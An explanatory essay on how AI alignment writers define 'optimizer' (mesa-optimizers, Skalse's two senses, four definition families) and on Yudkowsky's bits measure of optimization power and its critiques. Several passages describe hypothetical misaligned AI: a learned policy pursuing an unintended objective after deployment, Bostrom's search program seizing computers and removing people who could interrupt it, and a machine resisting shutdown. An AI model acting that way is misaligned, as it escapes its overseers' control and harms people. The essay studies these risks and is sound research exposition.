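# What counts as an optimizer in AI alignment, and how optimization power is measured

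## What does "optimizer" mean, and why do arguments about AI risk depend on it?

In mathematics, optimization means choosing the best item from a set of options. An optimization problem consists of the options and an objective function, which assigns each option a number. The best option is the one with the largest or smallest number, depending on the problem. For a delivery firm that wants the shortest route, the options are a long list of routes and the objective function is total distance. For a student who has to find the number x that makes (x − 3)² smallest, the options are all real numbers and the objective function is (x − 3)².

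The student can solve the problem directly with algebra, because a square can't be less than zero and this one is zero when x is 3. Gradient descent instead starts from a guess, computes the slope of the function there, moves a little way downhill and repeats. At a first guess of 0 the slope is −6, and moving downhill by a tenth of that amount brings the guess to 0.6. The next guesses are 1.08 and about 1.46, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 3. *Gradient Descent*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, compares the method to descending a mountain in the dark, when a hiker can see only the ground underfoot. It credits the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy with inventing the method in 1847.

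Machine learning applies this to a much larger problem. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a loss function scores how badly the network does its task. The options are all the possible settings of the weights. Towson University's *Gradient Descent* gives the rule for one common loss; for any loss L it reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

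where $w_t$ is the list of weights at step t, $\nabla L(w_t)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss engineers would really like to lower covers every input the model might ever meet, and nobody has that data. They compute the slope on training examples instead, which turns the method into stochastic gradient descent. For simple linear models the loss surface is a bowl, as Google's *Linear regression* explains, so the steps lead to the bottom. Neural networks come with no such guarantee. Training stops at weights that are good, and probably not the best there are.

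Engineers call the algorithm that makes these updates "the optimizer". The *torch.optim* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, describes an optimizer object that holds a current state and updates the parameters from the gradients. A large research literature compares optimizers in this sense. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, until developers of some large models, including DeepSeek-V4, switched to a newer optimizer named Muon. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two from matched starting points. Muon reached the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when training time was fixed instead. When writers on AI risk call a system an optimizer, they often mean something like a system that has plans. The engineering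 term doesn't imply this, so a reader who assumes the engineering sense will misread them.

### Five terms

Writers on AI risk define "optimizer" using a few terms from decision theory and probability, and chess can illustrate all of them.

A state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in. In chess, it is every position that a game could reach. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. "Capture the most valuable piece you can, otherwise push a pawn" is a weak chess policy.

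A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, such as loss, draw, and win, without measuring how much better one is than another. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to Optimization*, prefers to speak of an ordering of states, because "preference" can misleadingly suggest an agent with the ranking in its mind. For example, ranking the places in a crater by depth describes where a loose object tends to end up, though the object has no preferences.

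A utility function adds the missing information by giving each outcome a number, with the differences between numbers representing how much better one outcome is than another. Shifting all the numbers or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't affect which choices are best. Chess tournaments score a win 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and scoring them 2, 1 and 0 would be equivalent. Football leagues give 3, 1 and 0, which is the same preference ordering but a different utility function. If a player can either take a certain draw or gamble on a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, the draw is better under chess scoring (0.5 against an average of 0.4), but the gamble is better under football scoring (an average of 1.2 against 1).

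Bits measure improbability. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A beginner who picks at random among 32 legal moves has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the single best one, which is 5 bits. A one-in-a-million event carries about 19.9 bits.

### Optimized for something, or optimizing for something

Much of the confusion over the word "optimizer" comes from conflating what a system was optimized to do with what it optimizes for. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the first the system's purpose and the second, if there is one, its goal. Their example, a bottle cap, comes from Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object and does no optimizing itself. A designer did that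 earlier, by searching through possible shapes for one that would hold water.

An image classifier is a less obvious case of the same thing. It is heavily optimized, because training reduced its error rate over many steps. But when it labels a photograph, it usually just computes an answer, which doesn't require comparing options against a goal.

Humans are the standard example of a system that is both optimized and an optimizer. To a first approximation, natural selection optimized humans for passing on their genes. It also produced plants, but on Hubinger and colleagues' account, plants merely carry out rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. Humans also plan, mostly for goals other than spreading their genes, so a person can competently and deliberately choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and warn that it would not survive close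 scrutiny.

### The argument that needs the distinction

Filan illustrates the worry with a programmer who uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results, to find a policy for some environment. Unknown to the programmer, the policy itself optimizes, choosing actions by how well they score on an internal metric. So far that metric has risen and fallen with the reward, so nothing looks wrong. After deployment the two can diverge, and the policy may then steer the world toward outcomes nobody wanted.

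Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms that most later writing uses. The training process is the base optimizer. If the model it finds is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is from the Greek for "below"), and the objective it works toward is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify what the base optimizer scores but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to perform well in training.

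In their toy example, an agent in a maze earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward on every training maze, so we can't tell from the training score which of the two the agent has learned. If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may go to the doors. It may also get lost, which is an ordinary engineering failure, or it may use the skill it learned in training to reach the red objects.

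The risk argument is about that last outcome. The outcome alone doesn't show that the agent is an optimizer, since a simple reflex of turning toward red would produce much the same behaviour in an easy maze. The difference should appear as the surroundings become less like those in training. A reflex works only where it happens to fit, whereas an agent that computes its actions from an objective can find new ways to reach it, including extreme ones that no one saw in training. The argument therefore needs two claims to be true, that training can produce such an agent without anyone intending it and that the agent's objective can be wrong. If the first claim is false for some class of systems, those systems could still give wrong answers or fail clumsily, but they would not cause harm in this particular way.

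The remedy also depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues point out that developers who could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers might never need to solve the problem of giving them the right objective. But developers have to be able to recognize mesa-optimizers to prevent them. Filan wanted a definition that someone could check against a system's code before running it, largely so that people could avoid running dangerous optimizers. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that existing machine learning systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but left open whether later systems would. They also conceded in a footnote that their real worry was a coherent push in an unsafe direction, and that internal search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

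*Two Senses of "Optimizer"*, a short post by Joar Skalse (2019), one of that paper's co-authors, discusses how easily an argument can slide from one meaning to another. In one sense, an optimizer is something that runs an optimization algorithm, such as a program that solves scheduling problems. In the other, it is something that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as a human does. Something can be an optimizer in one sense but not the other. A solver for linear programs (a standard type of planning problem in business) runs an optimization algorithm but doesn't push its environment in any direction. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up its actions in a table learns to steer its environment, but its policy doesn't run an optimization algorithm.

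Skalse criticizes a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software whose only job is to search for solutions. Bostrom suggests that a sophisticated enough version would plan its own search, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. Skalse finds nothing in the passage that explains how a powerful algorithm becomes a system that acts on the world.

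One reply to the post was that the algorithm need not convert itself, because training can convert it. Gradient descent might produce a solver early on and later turn it into something that steers the world. Another reply was that the distinction between solving and steering isn't real, since every algorithm runs on a physical machine, which is part of the world it could affect. Skalse had anticipated that objection in a note at the end of the post, which compares two computers. One solves very large linear programs very fast. The other solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. These are plainly different machines, and the first might even be the better solver. Skalse seems right that the distinction is real. The reply about training is still a serious one, because it proposes a mechanism, which Bostrom's passage does not. Whether that mechanism operates in practice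 depends on the particular system, not on how "optimizer" is defined.

### Four families of definition

Researchers define the word differently, both formally and intuitively, according to *Optimization*, a reference page from Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents. Most definitions belong to one of four families.

- Small target: optimization has happened when an outcome ranks so high in some preference ordering that chance would very rarely produce one as good, an idea that Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned into a number of bits.
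- Internal search: an optimizer is a system that looks through options inside itself for those that score high on an objective it represents, which is the definition of Hubinger and colleagues.
- Movement toward target states: a system optimizes if it ends up in the same small set of states from many different starting points, and still gets there when something disturbs it on the way.
- Best prediction: a system is an optimizer if assuming that it pursues a goal predicts its behaviour better than any mechanical description does.

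These definitions differ in how much they include, sometimes on purpose. Altair wants a broad notion that includes balls rolling into basins, with agents as a narrower class within it, and expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents. Dovetail also treats agents as the worrying kind of optimizer, because they are "trying" to bring about changes and a ball is not. Calling a system an optimizer in this broad sense doesn't imply that it is dangerous, whereas under the internal-search definition it is a claim about how the system works internally and is much closer to a warning.

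### Six systems to try the definitions on

A definition is easiest to judge by the cases it lets in and keeps out. Six will recur:

- A bottle cap holds water in a bottle because it is rigid and has the right shape.
- A ball rolling into a valley comes to rest at the bottom from almost anywhere on the slopes.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets colder than a set temperature and off when it gets warmer.
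- Gradient descent changes a model's weights step by step so as to lower a loss.
- A chess engine, such as IBM's Deep Blue, looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move that comes out best.
- A language-model agent with tools is a neural network trained on text, which other software runs in a loop so that its output can search the web, run code or send messages in the course of a task.

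No one worries about the cap or the ball, so anyone who defines "optimizer" broadly enough to include them should explain why being an optimizer is cause for alarm. Programmers wrote both the chess engine's objective and its search, and anyone with the code can find them. The language-model agent has no equivalent code to inspect. Its developers chose a training objective and a user types in a request, but whatever turns that request into actions was produced by training and consists of billions of weights that no one wrote by hand.

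## How can optimization power be measured in bits?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, designed his measure for an observer who knows what a system wants and can see what it got. The observer ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, works out what share of them are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. The result is the system's optimization power in bits. As a formula, the rule in *Measuring Optimization Power* is

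$$\text{OP}(o) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } o)$$

where o is the outcome the system achieved and P is the default distribution, meaning the probability each outcome would have if the system weren't optimizing. Somebody has to choose that distribution, and the score depends on the choice. In the simplest case all outcomes are equally likely and the observer can just count them.

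Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, illustrates the measure with eight equally likely states.

| State the system reaches | States at least as good | Share of the total | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | about 1.4 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Only the ranking enters the calculation, so the best state would still be worth 3 bits if it became a trillion times more valuable.

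The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because real targets are often a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) points out that a Toyota Corolla contains about 10²⁹ atoms and that almost none of their possible arrangements is a working vehicle. By comparison, a system that tries a million options at random and keeps the best will typically score only about 20 bits.

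Scores for independent tasks add when the combined target is to do at least as well at each task. If a system hits a target of 1/4 in one task (2 bits) and a target of 1/8 in another (3 bits), the chance of doing at least as well at both by luck is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits. The combined score can be lower if only the total matters. Suppose each task has eight states worth 0 to 7 points, and the system reaches the second-best state in the first task and the best in the second, for a total of 13. Three of the 64 combinations reach 13 or more, so the score is only about 4.4 bits. One of the three has the two results swapped, which gives the same total but does worse in the second task, so it doesn't count toward the 5-bit score.

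An outcome can also score bits by luck. Someone who picks blindly among the eight states will get the full 3 bits one time in eight, and will average about 1.1. High scores are harder to explain by luck, and Yudkowsky treats a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence that some optimizer produced it. A commenter under his post compared this to a common mistake with p-values. If any optimizer that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, because the score measures only how unlikely an outcome that good is by chance, and a fair test also needs the probability that an optimizer would have produced it.

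The number of bits also doesn't depend on the stakes. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who forces the switch to the right position without knowing how it is set has performed one bit of optimization. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to prevent a particular coin from coming up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then encloses a star in solar collectors to power an endless check that the coin is gone. Under the formula, all of this counts as about one bit of optimization.

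### From optimization power to intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky how optimization power differs from wealth or political power, which also let people bring about unlikely outcomes. A commenter gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

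Yudkowsky agreed that bits alone don't measure intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition adds two conditions to optimization power, range and efficiency. Humans show range. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who has watched both can build either, and might use a honeycomb structure to strengthen the dam. Deep Blue played chess well enough to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but it had no abilities outside the game. If Kasparov had kicked the computer off the table to win, Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

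Yudkowsky's other condition is efficiency, which he includes because of natural selection. Natural selection works across many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it did so by running physical experiments. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky estimates that this took 3.85 billion years and some 10⁴⁴ experiments, and argues that human engineers with the same resources would produce far better designs. A definition based only on results would miss this difference, so he proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. He had also heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because those are resources the machine uses.

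Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and that economists would use a production function, which describes how output on a task changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky partly agreed and gave an example. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second mind hit a target about a trillion times smaller, and Yudkowsky suspected that it was better designed.

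Yudkowsky didn't think production functions solved the problem, though. Economists can compare unlike inputs and outputs because markets put prices on them, and someone still has to work out what those prices should be. An observer studying an unfamiliar mind can't assume that a unit of memory is worth two units of processing. Yudkowsky called his division "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Even this may not settle every comparison. A commenter on the post suggested that one mind might do better with a fixed amount of resources while another makes better use of extra resources, so their ranking would depend on the amount.

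*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) formalizes the features shared by experts' informal definitions of intelligence. Its measure is roughly an agent's average success across environments that random computer programs generate. An agent scores higher by succeeding in a wider range of environments, and the score doesn't depend on how small a target the agent hits in any one of them. But no computer can calculate the measure exactly, and someone still has to decide how much each environment should count. Yudkowsky's measure usually can't be calculated exactly either, because for most real problems nobody can list the outcomes or their probabilities. He offers it as an ideal for cruder estimates to approximate.

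### Power and effort

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from how hard a result was to get, which is how people tend to judge how impressive it is. Deep Blue is his example. Its programmers put in a fixed amount of work, and afterwards they could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. From their point of view the optimization happened once, but the program still had to find good moves in every game, just as Kasparov did. Yudkowsky would therefore compare Kasparov's power with Deep Blue's, and compare the programmers with something else that designs players, such as natural selection.

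The same confusion can make a problem seem to need no optimization once somebody has solved it. For example, programmers have written a program that plays provably perfect checkers. On Yudkowsky's measure, this program is as powerful as a checkers player can be. If only effort counted, perfect checkers would now take no optimization power, because anyone can run the program. Similarly, keeping a heartbeat steady takes no conscious thought, though the brainstem regulates it constantly.

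Counting every game separately has an odd consequence, as another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed. Imagine a robot that solves a puzzle with eight states and always reaches the best one. It scores 3 bits on the first puzzle, 3 on the second and 6 on the two together, so it seems to become more powerful each time someone hands it a puzzle. Dividing by the number of puzzles fixes that, but leaves another difficulty. A second robot sometimes reaches the best state and sometimes the second best, and on three attempts it scores 2, 2 and 3. Its average is 7/3, but those three attempts may have been unlucky. The commenter's solution was to give the two quantities separate names. The bits in a particular result are the optimization pressure that the robot exerted on that occasion, and its optimization power is the score it should get on average:

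$$\text{Power} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{system}}\left[\text{OP}(o)\right]$$

The average is over the outcomes the system tends to produce, and the default distribution inside OP stays the same. This seems a clear improvement when the question is what a system can do rather than what it did once. However, one observed outcome is no longer enough to determine the score, so the observer needs many trials or a good model of the system.

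In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the skilled effort that people or machines put into improving a system, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure the results a system gets. In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve.

### Easy problems with high scores

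A trivial task can get a high score if bits don't measure effort. Suppose a machine has to print the smallest whole number it can, zero or above, and it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, that is the best of ten billion possible numbers, and the machine scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same answer. Armstrong based this example on an objection by Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, who thought the measure mostly reflects how large a space of options someone chooses to consider. Often that space has no natural limit. A programmer who wants to compress the human genome could consider all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten, and the job would be about equally hard either way.

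Another commenter compared two tasks that both require a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the string has to be a music file that sounds good. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, though writing good music is much harder.

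Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the pattern, because that person's mind found a short program without noticeable effort. A different kind of mind, he argued, might struggle with the pattern and find music easy. His reply works for a solver that can only submit random strings and hear "yes" or "no", which would take longer to hit an alternating string than music. But a further comment changed the feedback. If the tester reports how close each string came, a solver that knows nothing in advance can fix the alternating string a little at a time, while music remains hard. So the difference in difficulty depends partly on the solver, but also on how the good options are arranged and what a searcher can learn from the bad ones, which a count of good options doesn't measure.

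Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made this point more generally in the discussion of *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure or a misleading one. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power a solution shows, and how much intelligence went into finding it. Legg still objected that Yudkowsky had introduced the number to quantify the power of a mind, yet a very simple algorithm on modest hardware would get an enormous score.

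Two tasks can score the same number of bits even when one seems much harder. A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raised an example from arithmetic and logic. One program has to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. Another has to find settings of true and false that make a long logical formula come out true. If the numbers are a thousand binary digits long, and the formula has a thousand variables and a single solution, a random guess has the same chance of success at each task, so both programs score 1,000 bits for a correct answer. But the first program only has to subtract, while nobody knows an efficient general method for solving the second kind of problem.

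I think Legg has the stronger argument if the number is meant to rank minds. Yudkowsky's three-way distinction keeps the measure useful for a narrower purpose, describing how unlikely a result was regardless of what produced it.

### Exhaustive search, kings and peasants

Tyler also objected that if the measure ignores time and computing resources, the algorithm that scores highest is usually exhaustive search, which no one considers clever because it just checks every option and keeps the best one.

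Armstrong replied that the score already reflects these limits, because it depends on the outcome a system actually achieves. Suppose an AI has to act within a year or be destroyed. If it is still working through its list when the year ends, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. If it instead stops in time and uses the best option found so far, checking a million options a second lets it cover about 3 × 10¹³ of them, for a score of roughly 45 bits. A second year would add only one more bit, while the subtraction program gets its 1,000 bits almost instantly.

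Armstrong's critic answered that the same algorithm would then have a different score for every time limit. At that speed, ten minutes of search would score about 29 bits and ten years about 48. Armstrong accepted this. The score applies to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, not to an algorithm alone. The critic agreed that the original objection largely failed, though he still doubted that a score on one problem should be called something as general as "optimization power".

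When the score measures the whole system, it also reflects the system's position in the world. Armstrong says a foolish king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, because people carry out the king's orders. He doesn't consider this a flaw, since he wants to measure how powerful a system is, not how powerful it might be elsewhere. Yudkowsky took the same view when a commenter asked whether amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky said it would make the man less powerful, and that if he could still get his way without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

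A capable AI program can therefore score close to zero on a disconnected computer and far higher once someone connects it to the internet. A low score may also reflect ambitious goals. Armstrong compares a system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical one that wants to write it while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The second will probably fail and score lower, although he thinks it is plausibly more dangerous.

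### How much is one bit of observation worth?

What a system can observe also affects its score. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how many extra bits of optimization a system can gain from observing one more bit.

One bit of observation can add many bits of optimization. For example, suppose a lock has 20 switches and a hidden coin. If the coin shows heads, the lock opens only when every switch is up, and if it shows tails, only when every switch is down. Random settings open the lock about once in a million tries, so opening it counts as 20 bits of optimization. An agent that can't see the coin has to guess, so it opens the lock half the time and averages 10 bits. An agent that sees the coin opens the lock every time and gets 20 bits. Seeing the coin therefore adds 10 bits, and with 2,000 switches it would add 1,000.

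The observation doubles the score in both versions of the lock, and one argument in the discussion of Wentworth's question suggests why. An agent that can't make an observation can still guess the result and act on the guess. If the observation is yes-or-no, guessing the more rewarding answer earns at least half the average score of an agent that sees. One participant saw no reason to assume any fixed cap on the gain from an observation, whether double or a hundred times, without solid proof. The guessing argument does prove a cap of double for a single yes-or-no observation when Yudkowsky's scores are averaged, because those scores are never negative.

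A second argument is based on counting policies. An agent with eight possible actions and nothing to observe has eight policies. If it can observe one bit, it chooses an action for each value of the bit, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 policies. This raises the number of policies from 3 bits to 6, and a second observed bit would raise it to 12. Since an agent can't bring about more distributions of outcomes than it has policies, this suggests that the possible gains grow exponentially with the number of observed bits.

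The bits need not be equally useful. A participant described a scrambling function whose output is unpredictable until the last input bit arrives and completely predictable afterwards. Even here, the last bit at most doubles the average score, although it seems to provide all the value. Someone who lacks only that bit can guess it and will be right half the time.

Wentworth's example of a hidden bit breaks the doubling rule. An agent chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome depends on whether its choice matches the hidden bit. Without seeing the bit, the agent has even odds with either choice, so it performs no optimization. Once it sees the bit, it can force either outcome, which is one bit of optimization. This breaks the rule because doubling zero gives zero. The average used for the lock would assign the agent half a bit even when it can't see the hidden bit, purely from lucky guesses. So whether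 one observation can more than double a system's optimization power depends on whether the measure counts lucky guesses.

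## Measured against what, and does it matter how much better an outcome is?

A careless choice of default distribution can make anything look like a powerful optimizer. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's 2023 review of proposed measures, imagined a list of outcomes with one entry for "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a huge number of entries for ways of breaking them. If there are a million such ways and every entry counts as equally likely, a stone lying on the ground scores about 20 bits because it breaks no laws.

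Yudkowsky's formula avoids this by using the probability of each outcome without optimization, and we would expect the laws of physics to hold even if a stone were missing. But "without optimization" can mean several things. For example, if a language-model agent fixes a bug in a program, the fix might measure hundreds of bits compared with random typing. It measures 2 bits compared with an older model that fixes such bugs one time in four, and zero bits if a human engineer would certainly have fixed the bug otherwise.

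### Taking the system out of the world

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Altair considered what it could mean for the system to be absent. The matter that makes it up could be gone. The matter could still be there but not acting, which requires defining "not acting". Or the system could never have existed. He found this easier to imagine for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

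Armstrong found a related difficulty with his eight equally likely states. A full description of a world includes whether the system is in it. Eight worlds are equally likely without the system, but only the one it brings about can happen when it is present. To score the result, an observer has to pair each world that contains the system with a world that lacks it and call the two "the same apart from the system". But most of the worlds that contain the system are impossible, because the system would have prevented them. Armstrong thought the observer would need some kind of coarse-graining, which means ignoring most details and grouping worlds that share a few chosen features. For a robot that tidies a room, the observer could group worlds by whether the room is tidy, regardless of whether the robot is in it.

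A commenter on Altair's post proposed using as the default distribution whatever would follow if the system's output were replaced with random noise. For an AI that acts on the world only through a network cable, this would mean sending random signals down the cable, and for a person it could mean sending random nerve signals down the spinal cord. A paralysed person would then not score lower for being unable to raise an arm, because no pattern of signals would raise it. This separates optimization power from physical power, which Armstrong deliberately doesn't do in his comparison of the king and the peasant.

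Altair objected that natural selection and car factories have no obvious list of outputs to randomize, and that someone would have to justify treating all outputs as equally likely. Another objection was that random output can be very destructive. A car with random signals going to its controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver just sits there. Suppose random signals leave the car undamaged in only one run out of 1,024. A program that never starts the engine would then score 10 bits for keeping the car intact. The commenter replied that most random outputs do little unless the system controls something already built to have large effects, such as a bulldozer. That is true, but cars are also built to have large effects, as are many of the machines and accounts that people connect to AI systems.

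Abram Demski, another researcher who works on the theory of agents, objects that the observer has to find the agent before leaving it out. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The friend's optimization power is measured by comparing this result with what random turns would achieve. With ten intersections, three choices at each, and only one route that gets there in time, random turns have a 1 in 59,049 chance of success, so arriving in time counts as about 15.8 bits of optimization.

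Yudkowsky himself gives arrival much better odds than that, though. He expects to arrive whichever way the friend turns, because he thinks the friend knows the way. If he is 99% sure of arriving, the arrival scores only about 0.01 bits. To get the larger number, he has to forget that the driver is competent but keep everything else he knows about the car, the roads and the airport. Demski accepts that people can often do this, but suspects that any general procedure for it would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. He therefore thinks the measure can be used to check agents that an observer has already located, but not to find them.

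One reply was that people often make such comparisons and get meaningful results. Someone who admires a friend's competence can imagine a typical person in the friend's place. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses doesn't need to forget anything, because they had no optimizer in mind. Demski agreed about the everyday practice but still doubted that anyone could turn it into satisfying mathematics without a detector. His objection seems right for his purpose. An engineer can measure how strongly a particular program steers a test environment by running the test without the program, but can't use the same comparison to find out whether a trained network contains an optimizer, because nobody has said which part to remove.

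### Is the score about the world or about the observer?

The probabilities themselves are also disputed. Garrett Baker, commenting on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's review, complained that learning more about how a system works seems to make its results less optimized. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm, and so knows where it will end up, would have to conclude that it is no longer an optimizer.

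Altair replied that Yudkowsky intended the measure as a direct application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. It measures how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, whether or not the observer believes one is. The programmer's knowledge makes the result unsurprising, but it doesn't change how surprising the result would be without an optimizer. Baker still thought this was an odd way to define anything, since nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts what we see. Altair answered that bits only measure how much optimization happens, as length measures how much of an object there is. He defines optimization itself as a system's state moving up an ordering.

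That didn't satisfy another commenter, who thought that length is a property of objects in a way that Yudkowsky's bits aren't. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a sensible default distribution should reflect this. But estimating how likely a taco is to turn up in each place is most of what the measure was supposed to provide. Altair hoped to base a more objective version on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. On his account, an ice cube has a lower complexity than the same water in liquid form, whatever anyone believes about it. He was trying to extend the idea to optimization and said he was still working through the mathematics.

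A more practical answer, from the example of the tidying robot, is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the robot. Suppose an observer gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits, none of which come from uncertainty about the robot. If the observer becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, and halves the probability, the score rises to 12 bits. To avoid relying on an imagined world, an experimenter can run a controlled experiment instead, setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only once.

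The experiment answers Baker, since how often rooms tidy themselves is a fact about rooms. But measuring a probability of 1 in 2,048 takes thousands of rooms, and if none of them becomes tidy, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the robot's score. The experimenter also has to choose whether to compare against an empty room or a room with the robot switched off. And for something like natural selection on Earth, nobody can run the comparison.

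### A default distribution for every system

Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing Compatibility with Strategy Stealing* proposes a single default baseline for all systems. It applies Yudkowsky's idea to whole models by comparing them with quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of available actions, such as the best 10%. If a model does as well as a random pick from the best thousandth, but no better, its optimization power is log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Which actions fall in the best thousandth depends on how the actions are distributed to begin with. For that starting distribution, Hubinger suggests a universal prior, which gives simple policies more weight than complicated ones. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program for a policy halves the policy's weight.

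This default gives low scores to some of the easy problems that scored high in the last section. "Print 0" is a short program however many digits the printer can handle, so a machine that prints 0 scores only a few bits. So does a program that alternates ones and zeros ten million times. But a program's length doesn't depend on how long it takes to run, so exhaustive search is also a short program, and a machine that solves a very hard puzzle by trying every possibility will score low too.

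Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, pointed out that Yudkowsky's measure with a universal prior is essentially one version of her definition of goal-directed intelligence, if the goal and the beliefs about the environment are fixed. That version takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as a given policy and subtracts the length of a description of the goal and beliefs. The larger the difference, the more intelligent the policy. Another version also takes computing time and memory into account.

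Kosoy's remark included a correction for the complexity of the goal, and Hubinger agreed with it. Hubinger wanted to test whether a training method serves some goals better than others, for example whether it is better at making money for a company than at leaving the world in a good state. Suppose the same planner runs first with a goal that takes 100 bits to describe and then with one that takes 10,000. A program that serves the second goal well will usually have to contain the longer description, so such programs are much rarer under the universal prior. Without the correction, the planner could appear some 9,900 bits more powerful the second time, though only its goal has changed.

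A commenter argued that even a policy that fills trillions of pages can count as simple. If someone in a very simple universe writes the policy down in a prominent place, a short program can produce it by simulating that universe and reading it off. A universal prior therefore replaces the observer's choice of baseline with a fixed rule, but the rule can give odd answers, and no computer can calculate it in its pure form. In the discussion under *What is optimization power, formally?*, Armstrong later called optimization power a good informal concept, and a better one than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

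### When a ranking isn't enough

Even with an agreed default, the measure depends only on the order of outcomes, so when results are uncertain, a system with lower expected utility (the average, weighted by probability) can score higher. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, because two thirds of the default outcomes are at least as good. A system that tosses a fair coin between the worst outcome and the best has an expected utility of only 2, but it averages 0.79 bits.

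The problem is worse when the comparison is with doing nothing. The default distribution has an expected utility of 2.33, and its outcomes average 0.72 bits. Replacing it with a guaranteed utility of 3 raises expected utility but lowers the score, while replacing it with the coin toss lowers expected utility but raises the score.

Armstrong found the same problem among his eight states. An even chance of the best state and the fourth best averages 2 bits, the same score as the second-best state. The gamble is far better than the second-best state if only the best state is worth trillions, and far worse if the second-best state is worth almost as much as the best, but the two options score the same in both cases.

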